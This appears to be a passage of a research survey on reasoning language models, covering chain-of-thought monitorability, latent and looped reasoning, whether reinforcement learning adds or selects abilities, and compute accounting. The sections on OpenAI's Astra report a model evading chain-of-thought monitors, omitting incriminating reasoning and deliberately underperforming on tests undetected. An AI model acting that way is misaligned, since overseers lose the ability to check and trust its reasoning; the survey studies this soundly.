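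These experiments measure whether a chain reports an influence, not whether it contributes to the computation. Copying a professor's answer takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The same model may still need thousands of tokens to solve an olympiad problem, and those tokens may hold every intermediate result. Anthropic's researchers found that models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, but the harder questions didn't make the hints any harder to use.

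In 2025, METR varied the difficulty of the hints. When a hint was too complicated for models to use without writing out their reasoning, they almost always used it openly. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain such results by distinguishing a chain that justifies an answer, which can omit anything, from one that computes it, which has to contain at least the results that later steps depend on. The text may still be hard for a person to follow.

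### Reasoning without text

A written token conveys at most 17 bits because it is one of about 130,000 options, while R1's layers pass each other vectors of 7,168 numbers. Latent reasoning is computation that a model does in such vectors instead of in words.

One approach feeds the vector from the top of the stack back in at the bottom, in place of a token. This keeps the serial steps and removes the text. Models have mostly learned it by imitating written chains, because reinforcement learning needs to know how probable each step was, and a vector doesn't come from a list of options with known probabilities. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, estimate that probability. They run each step several times with random parts of the network switched off, fit a bell curve to the resulting vectors, and score the vector h that the model actually used:

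log π(h) ≈ −(d/2) · log(2πσ²) − ‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²).

Here d is the length of the vector, μ is the average of the repeated runs, and σ² is their spread. Training moves μ toward h if the final answer is right and away from h if it is wrong. The model also learns when to stop.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised pass@16 on GSM8K from 67.5% to 70.3%, but single-answer accuracy rose only from 55.2% to 55.3%. The latter score was 1.2 points higher than that of a version fine-tuned on written chains, and the method used 75% fewer reasoning steps. Vectors can thus replace words on short arithmetic problems. The main tests used grade-school mathematics and at most 12 latent steps, so they are weak evidence about problems for which large reasoning models write thousands of tokens.

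The other approach, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs the same layers more than once before producing each token. Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that passes each token through its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without storing extra parameters. The model still writes ordinary tokens, but it can do more computation between tokens.

### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

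On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including Astra, were no more than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The Chinese news report *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) explains this depth as the length of the longest chain of steps that must run one after another.

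It is less clear what OpenAI has confirmed about looping itself. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would be an admission that Astra uses it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* instead attributes the point about limited use to The Information's article. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention looping. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" looped.

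OpenAI agrees that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the serial argument, because a model can do such tasks without writing the steps down.

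The dispute is mainly about why Astra became harder to monitor. Pachocki said that monitoring may get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence. Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting looping and taking it further. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that total depth matters more than looping, since 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

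In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning that they predicted text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improved this kind of reasoning. These results support Pachocki's view that monitoring would get harder anyway, but they don't rule out architecture as a contributing cause.

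### What a token count measures

If a model with n parameters runs all its layers R times for each token, T tokens take roughly

2 · n · R · T

operations. With two passes, 10,000 tokens cost about as much as 20,000 tokens from the same model with one pass, and contain as many serial steps. Anyone who compares the two by length alone would conclude that the looped model had used half as much test-time compute.

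If Pachocki's figure is right, this correction for depth is at most about twofold for Astra relative to GPT-4. That is small compared with the difference in output length between ordinary and reasoning models, which can be more than tenfold. The correction would matter much more for a model that repeated its layers dozens of times or varied the number of passes from token to token.

Token counts can mislead even when two models have the same depth, because a better model may get more done per token. Raschka argues this in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to a Chinese edition of the essay, 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he thinks stronger models write shorter chains mostly because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody takes this to mean that Sol hides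 its reasoning. For a single model with a fixed number of passes, token count remains a good measure of test-time compute. Comparing different models requires the number of operations, which OpenAI has not published for o1 or o3.

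## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points without giving it any worked solutions to imitate. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more likely to produce the best of the solutions it could already write. If training only selects among existing solutions, more reinforcement learning can't enable the model to solve problems that the base model couldn't.

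People who argue about this often mean different things by a "new ability". Before training, a correct solution may be:

- never sampled, meaning that the base model wouldn't produce it in any realistic number of attempts
- rarely sampled, for instance once in 50 or 1,000 attempts
- not reliably usable, meaning that the base model produces it fairly often, or would with a better prompt, but not often enough for someone who reads only one answer

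No experiment can prove that a base model would never find a solution. Even if 1,024 attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%.

### Base models catch up at large k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0. The scores, in percent, depend on the number of samples:

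| Samples (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 63.8 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 50.0 |

Training nearly doubles pass@1, but from k = 4 the base model leads, because the trained model has lost the harder problem entirely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, code and questions about images, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with few samples per problem, but as the number of samples grew, the models without reinforcement learning caught up and usually overtook them.

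They also followed one GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, testing it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training (scores in percent):

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model at k = 256. Their statement that base models consistently do better at large k is therefore too strong, though coverage clearly declines with longer training.

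The lists of solved problems support the selection view more directly. On the 2024 AIME, the base 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a trained coding model solved 20 problems, and its starting model solved 19 of these. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

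By contrast, a 7B model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k, so a teacher can supply solutions that the student rarely or never writes. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly raised the frequency of solutions the base model already sampled, and the trained model lost some of the rare ones.

### Lucky guesses

Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one, and a language model can guess better than at random. Lucky guesses may therefore inflate a base model's pass@k at large k, as they probably did for Pythia-160M on MATH.

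Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing. They removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The base model also overtook the trained model in programming when both were given many attempts, and there a guess almost never passes all the tests.

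In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter score, CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the DAPO team trained from it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the 2024 and 2025 AIME the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

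The trained model's lead was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions. On Minerva, a set with many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each chain and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but it may be more likely to accept solutions written in the style of a reasoning model.

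Their theoretical argument is simple. Suppose a sound chain of thought leads to the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with probability β, and a share p of the chains are sound. With large groups, GRPO's average advantage is then

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound chain, and −p(α − β)/σ for a flawed one,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and p = 0.3, these come to about +1.0 and −0.43. As long as α is larger than β, rewarding answers also favors sound reasoning on average.

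This mechanism can only work on sound chains that the model already samples, so it explains how they become more common but not how they first appear. But the experimental gap at k = 1,024 suggests that, for some AIME problems, none of the base model's samples contained a sound solution. The base model could still produce such solutions, but too rarely for them to appear in those samples.

### How rare solutions disappear

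Rewarding a model for right answers can make it lose the ability to reach some of them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this reversal pass@k inversion. He traces it to problems that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a good chance of solving at least once in 256.

If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 92.3% chance (0.99⁸) of containing no right answer, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce in an all-wrong group. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model more likely to use its usual approaches. The rare solution may therefore become too improbable to be sampled before training has reinforced it often enough.

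If training could average over every possible response, this wouldn't happen on a problem considered alone. A correct solution with probability w would rise to

w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w),

where β is the strength of the update. With β = 3, a 1% solution would rise to 17%. In Zhou's account, inversion therefore comes from learning from small samples.

To test the idea, Zhou changed the training rule for risky problems. The method draws eight responses to each problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is right, it trains on the problem with GRPO. If all are wrong, it only penalizes drift from the base model on that problem. Across three training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at large k compared with ordinary GRPO, so some of the coverage loss comes from the training recipe. But the method only protects rare solutions, and Zhou doesn't claim that it finds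 ones the base model lacks.

### When a pass@1 gain must cost coverage

In October 2026, Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved that inversion can be unavoidable even without sampling error. The proof uses an idealized model that has a fixed set of strategies and applies them to all problems. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q(x, j). If the model uses strategy j with probability w(j), its chance of solving problem x is

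p(x) = Σ w(j) · q(x, j), summed over the strategies.

Reinforcement learning changes how often the model uses each strategy:

new w(j) ∝ w(j) · e^(τ·f(j)).

Here f(j) is the average success of strategy j over all problems, and τ is the amount of training. Training shifts probability from strategies that work less well on average to those that work better.

The earlier two-problem example fits this model closely if the base model uses strategies A and B half the time each. A always solves the first problem but never the second, while B solves only the second, 4% of the time. The success rates are 0.50 and 0.02, as before. Training favors A because it has the higher average success rate. Once the model uses A 95% of the time, the rates are 0.95 and 0.002, and the base model again leads from k = 4.

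Liu's conclusions rest on two assumptions. The first is that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. Every update that raises pass@1 then makes at least one problem less likely to be solved, so a training method that lets no problem get worse can't raise pass@1. The second is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest problems. Under both assumptions, the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some k.

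Both assumptions hold in the example, but they can easily fail. Suppose the model also had a strategy C that always solved the first problem and solved the second half the time. The model could then improve on both by using C more often. Even if each strategy is the best one for some problem, another that is nearly as good everywhere can replace it without any loss.

The abstract's claim that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is true only within this model. The model assumes that the strategies and their success rates are fixed, so training cannot add a strategy or improve how well an existing one is carried out. The theorem therefore does not establish whether training can produce solutions that the base model never samples. It does show that rare solutions can become rarer just because problems compete for the same probability.

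Liu compared the theory with Zhou's published results. On Omni-MATH, the GRPO-trained model's lead over the base model shrank from 14.9 points at k = 1 to 3.0 at k = 64, and at k = 256 the base model was ahead by 0.8. On MATH-500, the curves hadn't crossed by k = 256. These results agree with the theory, but nobody has measured whether a real language model's strategies satisfy the two assumptions.

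### Longer and more varied training

NVIDIA's ProRL project tested prolonged training because its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and ended before the model had explored much. NVIDIA reports that the longer training could expand what its models were able to solve. Wen and colleagues describe the result as more mixed, saying that new reasoning patterns appeared but that ProRL's developers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

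NVIDIA's related report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one such training run. It started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, covering mathematics, code, science, instruction following and 96 kinds of logic puzzle. From time to time, the developers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty for drifting from it wouldn't stop further progress.

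Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on the puzzles, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether coverage grew. The starting model had also learned from R1's solutions, so it wasn't an ordinary base model. Some of the gain on the puzzles may come from learning to format the answers.

AceReason-Nemotron, another NVIDIA project, provides better evidence for wider coverage. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers found statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, including a lasting lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely. Ring-Zero's pass@1024 also rose early in training before leveling off. In both cases, training appears to have enabled the model to find solutions that were previously extremely rare or absent.

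ProRL's gains eventually plateaued too. NVIDIA's follow-up method, BroRL, samples more responses to each problem instead of only adding training steps. This should help with rare solutions, since a solution that the model produces 1% of the time has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. Yue and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they increased the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32, but their base model still solved more problems than the trained model at large k.

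### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning can improve a model without telling it which answers are right, the improvement can't come from learning what is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several uninformative or misleading rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
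| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random chance | 21.4 |
| The required answer format | 13.8 |

In theory, the effects of random rewards should cancel out, because they push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Because clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, even random rewards can strengthen the model's existing behaviors. One such behavior in this Qwen model was writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often brought no gain for Llama or OLMo models, which lacked similarly helpful behaviors.

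Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that the misleading rewards make the model switch to recalling memorized answers.

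However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study that found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains.

The prompt accounts for part of the effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), much of the apparent gain only brought the Qwen model up to the score it got without the chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly object that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted version of its base model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with strings of random tokens, again with random rewards, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

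These experiments concern abilities that a model has but doesn't use reliably. They don't show that correct rewards work the same way, because the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. But they are a good reason to distrust a method tested only on Qwen models and MATH-500. Many open experiments on outcome and step rewards used Qwen models, so some of their gains may reflect what those models learned in pretraining.

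### Reasoning habits present before training

Results with random rewards suggest that the starting model matters. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated which of its properties matter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same training, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

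Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed four habits much more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. To test whether these habits explained why Qwen improved more during reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well.

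Longer output alone doesn't seem to explain Llama's improvement, because Llama finished at only 30–35% when the researchers replaced the reasoning in the examples with placeholder tokens of the same length. Llama also matched Qwen's progress without any Countdown examples after more pretraining on mathematical text selected for the four habits.

In one condition, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two habits, so it selected habits by how useful they were in the game. But it also raised a low score to 60%, and a model can have the right habits without being able to win. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning needs suitable behavior to start from, at least in small models on one kind of puzzle. It doesn't rule out that the trained model can do something new with that behavior.

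### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only favors solutions that the base model already considers likely, it should be possible to get the same result without training. Power sampling, a method by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, attempts this. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, describe it as sampling a whole response y with probability

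π_α(y | x) ∝ P(y | x)^α,

where P is the base model's probability and α is at least 1. A larger α gives more weight to responses that were already likely.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses, a right one with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with 0.3 each. With α = 4, the right one rises to 61%. If the right response has probability 0.3 and the wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.3, it falls to 19%. Xiao and colleagues proved the general rule. If A(α) is the chance of a right answer, then

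dA/dα = A · (1 − A) · δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Sharpening helps only where the model already tends to give correct solutions a higher probability.

A real model has far too many possible responses to list, so the method proposes changes to parts of a response and accepts or rejects them according to their probability. Karan and Du reported that this method, with no training, came close to GRPO's results on MATH-500. This seemed to strongly support the selection view, though results differed on harder problems.

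### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared several explanations for the gain from reinforcement learning on the same model and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and using no supervised fine-tuning. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. They then tried to reproduce this gain by changing how the base model wrote its responses.

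Power sampling raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the trained model's 84.4%. On the AIME, it did no better than taking the most probable token at every step. The result counts against plain sharpening as an explanation, though the sampler also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, and more responses got stuck in repetition.

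The researchers then used the two models together to generate text, comparing their most probable tokens at each position. If the tokens matched, the next token was sampled from the base model as usual. If they differed, the program used the trained model's most probable token. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but these substitutions raised the AIME score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for this model, a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model.

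The trained model's usual first word was "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tested how much that word contributed by itself:

| How the response was written | AIME pass@1 (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7 | 51% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4 | 90.5% |
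| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 100% |

A single word with no mathematical content recovered about a third of the gain. This part is elicitation, because the base model could already do better given only a different start. The later choices added another 5.2 points, and the base model's own top choices at the same positions couldn't replace them.

These later choices involved much more than writing "Wait" more often. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 tries, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. Fixed rules that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut the base model's score to 4.5%, and forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening cut it to 0.3%. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, along with many less obvious choices of wording and direction.

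The phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle is a little misleading. The mixed responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% means that roughly 250 tokens per response came from the other model. Each of those tokens also affects everything the base model writes afterward, and the mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution when another model steers it, but not that it could have found that solution on its own.

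Borrowing also kept more of the base model's variety. In a larger run, the scores in percent were:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained one at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Combining the two solved more problems than the trained model alone, though the combination's lead over the base model could be chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate what it has learned, because training brings an avoidable loss of variety along with the useful choices. However, these scores count only final answers, and 256 random guesses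 would include the correct answer to an AIME problem 23% of the time.

All of these results come from small models with short token limits, and the experiments with the opening word used only the 4B model. That model's pass@1 before training varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, so small differences mean little. R1-Zero started from a far larger model and trained on much longer responses, so the balance between selecting existing abilities and adding new ones could be different for it.

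The base model's high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who can't check the answers. The base model solved 16.7% of the 120 problems with a majority vote over 16 samples, while the trained model solved 19.3% with a single sample. Training therefore produced more correct answers than voting did, even where the base model's samples already included every solution.

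## How much of the overall gain each factor explains

Reasoning training teaches a model to use a long chain of thought. The benefit of training therefore depends on how long the answers are, and the benefit of longer answers depends on the training. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

| Illustrative numbers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 10 | 15 |
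| After reasoning training | 25 | 75 |

The total gain is 65 points. If training comes first, it adds 15 points and longer answers add the other 50. If longer answers come first, they add 5 points and training adds 60. Training therefore accounts for 23% or 92% of the gain, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives training 37.5 points and length 27.5, but the equal split of the 45 points that appear only when both are present is just a convention.

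The top right cell is the hardest to measure because an ordinary model can't make good use of a very long answer. The closest public figure for GPT-4o is its four-point gain on the AIME from voting over 64 samples.

### Thinking on and off

Some models let users switch the chain of thought off, which changes the output without changing the parameters. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization* is a method for training a model with its thinking section left empty, and *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives scores for Qwen3-4B in both modes. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) does the same for a model that answers college-level questions about images, from a test called MMMU. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of models that have to defuse a bomb together, and *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*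 (2026) compares the two modes on a task that Qwen3-32B finds easy. Scores are in percent:

| Model and test | Thinking off | Small budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 26.9 | – | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 45.0 | – | 56.8 |
| Skywork-R1V3, MMMU | 68.9 | 61.6 (1,024 tokens) | 76.0 (16,000 tokens) |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash, bomb game | 20.4 | 30.6 (4,096 tokens) | 59.7 (no limit) |
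| Qwen3-32B, easy task | 96.1 | – | 97.6 |

The benefit of thinking ranges from 1.5 points to 47, and with a small token budget it can be negative. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that skipping the thinking section gave better results than thinking with the same token budget. One explanation, from *The Coupling Tax* (2026), is that a model in thinking mode tends to spend extra tokens on reasoning instead of on its answer.

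Switching thinking off also doesn't restore the model as it was before reasoning training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba added the thinking-off mode only after reinforcement learning. With thinking off, some reasoning still appears in the answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote reflective phrases in this mode, and that its AIME answers were 2.7 times as long as those of an older Qwen chat model.

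Further training can greatly improve the thinking-off mode. Two stages of training with an empty thinking section raised Qwen3-4B's AIME score in this mode by 37 points, from 26.9% to 63.7%, while its answers still averaged about 7,200 tokens. A third stage raised the score to 75.1%, slightly above that of the original thinking mode, using 10,500 tokens instead of 18,000. The model could already reason well in its thinking mode, so some of the 37-point gain may come from learning to use an existing ability in shorter answers.

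### Two ways to split the same gain

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain as an amount of pretraining. Its authors, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and the compute used to pretrain them. They then calculated

compute-equivalent gain = (pretraining compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score) / (training compute of the ordinary model).

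To match o1's score on GPQA Diamond without reasoning, OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining as it used for GPT-4o. For Anthropic's Claude models, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the ones without reasoning.

One analysis separated the effects of training and test-time compute by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thinking can be on or off. It assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. About half of the gain appeared with thinking off. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times each from training and thinking.

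Even with thinking off, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this. He drew a trend line through the newer model's scores at different lengths and read off what it would have scored with as few tokens as the older model. The gains are in percentage points:

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
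|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord adds training first, so he attributes to length everything that training and length achieve only together. Adding length first would require Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write up to 30 times as much, and neither analysis includes such a test. If that model gained as little from extra tokens as GPT-4o did from voting, nearly all of the improvement would be attributed to training. Ord acknowledges that training made the long reasoning chains useful. His result is best read as a statement about cost, namely that users have to pay for long answers every time to get most of the improvement. It rests on a few data points from one pair of models and on a guess about how Anthropic built the second.

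In a cleaner experiment on imitation, *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had one teacher answer the same questions with thinking on and off, and trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on each set of answers. On open-ended mathematics questions, the 7B student scored 66.3% when trained on reasoning traces and 45.0% when trained without them. A 3B student trained on traces beat a 14B student trained without them, by 55.4% to 53.6%.

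However, the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so training and running the students took more compute. At equal compute rather than equal size, larger students trained on ordinary answers usually did as well as or better than smaller ones trained on traces. Traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters. A developer could also get most of the benefit by training on ordinary answers first and using traces for only the last 25–50% of the examples.

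### Reinforcement learning compute against test-time compute

OpenAI has said more about how o3's compute compares with o1's than about how much either model used. Its researchers told reporters that o3 and the smaller o4-mini had more than ten times the training compute of earlier versions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that a similar tenfold difference on OpenAI's launch chart almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. The chart includes an early version of o1 that solves about 25% of the AIME with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that compute included pretraining, the model would probably have solved almost nothing.

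OpenAI also reported that o3 outperforms o1 at equal latency and cost. Longer answers therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though the two models differ in more than answer length and reinforcement learning.

Ord bases his estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning produces the same gain as 100 times more test-time compute on OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he derives from it a rule of thumb that ten times the reinforcement learning gives the same gain as about three times as many tokens per answer. As a check, he points out that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. The second comparison fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

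Even at that rate, the early increases in reinforcement learning took little extra compute. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%, while tripling the tokens triples the compute needed for every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI to suggest that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025.

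Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that test-time compute is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve with enough of it. But it raises three objections to the rest of Ord's argument:

- The 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts with unlabeled axes.
- Better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though with much less compute than o1 or o3.
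- The cost of a given result falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model charged more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds.

The first two objections are good reasons not to apply Ord's exact ratio to current models. The third doesn't affect the ratio, but it makes long answers less of a lasting burden. If o1's answers also grew longer during training, more reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length would improve results even less than Ord estimates.

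The compute spent on a model's reinforcement learning is also a poor measure of how much the model benefits from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The model still did well on benchmarks because it had first learned to imitate reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

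### How pretraining changes the return

These comparisons show little about how much the base model contributes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the base model systematically using chess, where small models can learn to play and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on puzzles with synthetic chains of thought, which list several possible continuations in chess moves, without words. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for playing every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

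Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pass@1 approximately followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

C is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. L is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts human games better. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f(L) is the score when C equals C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

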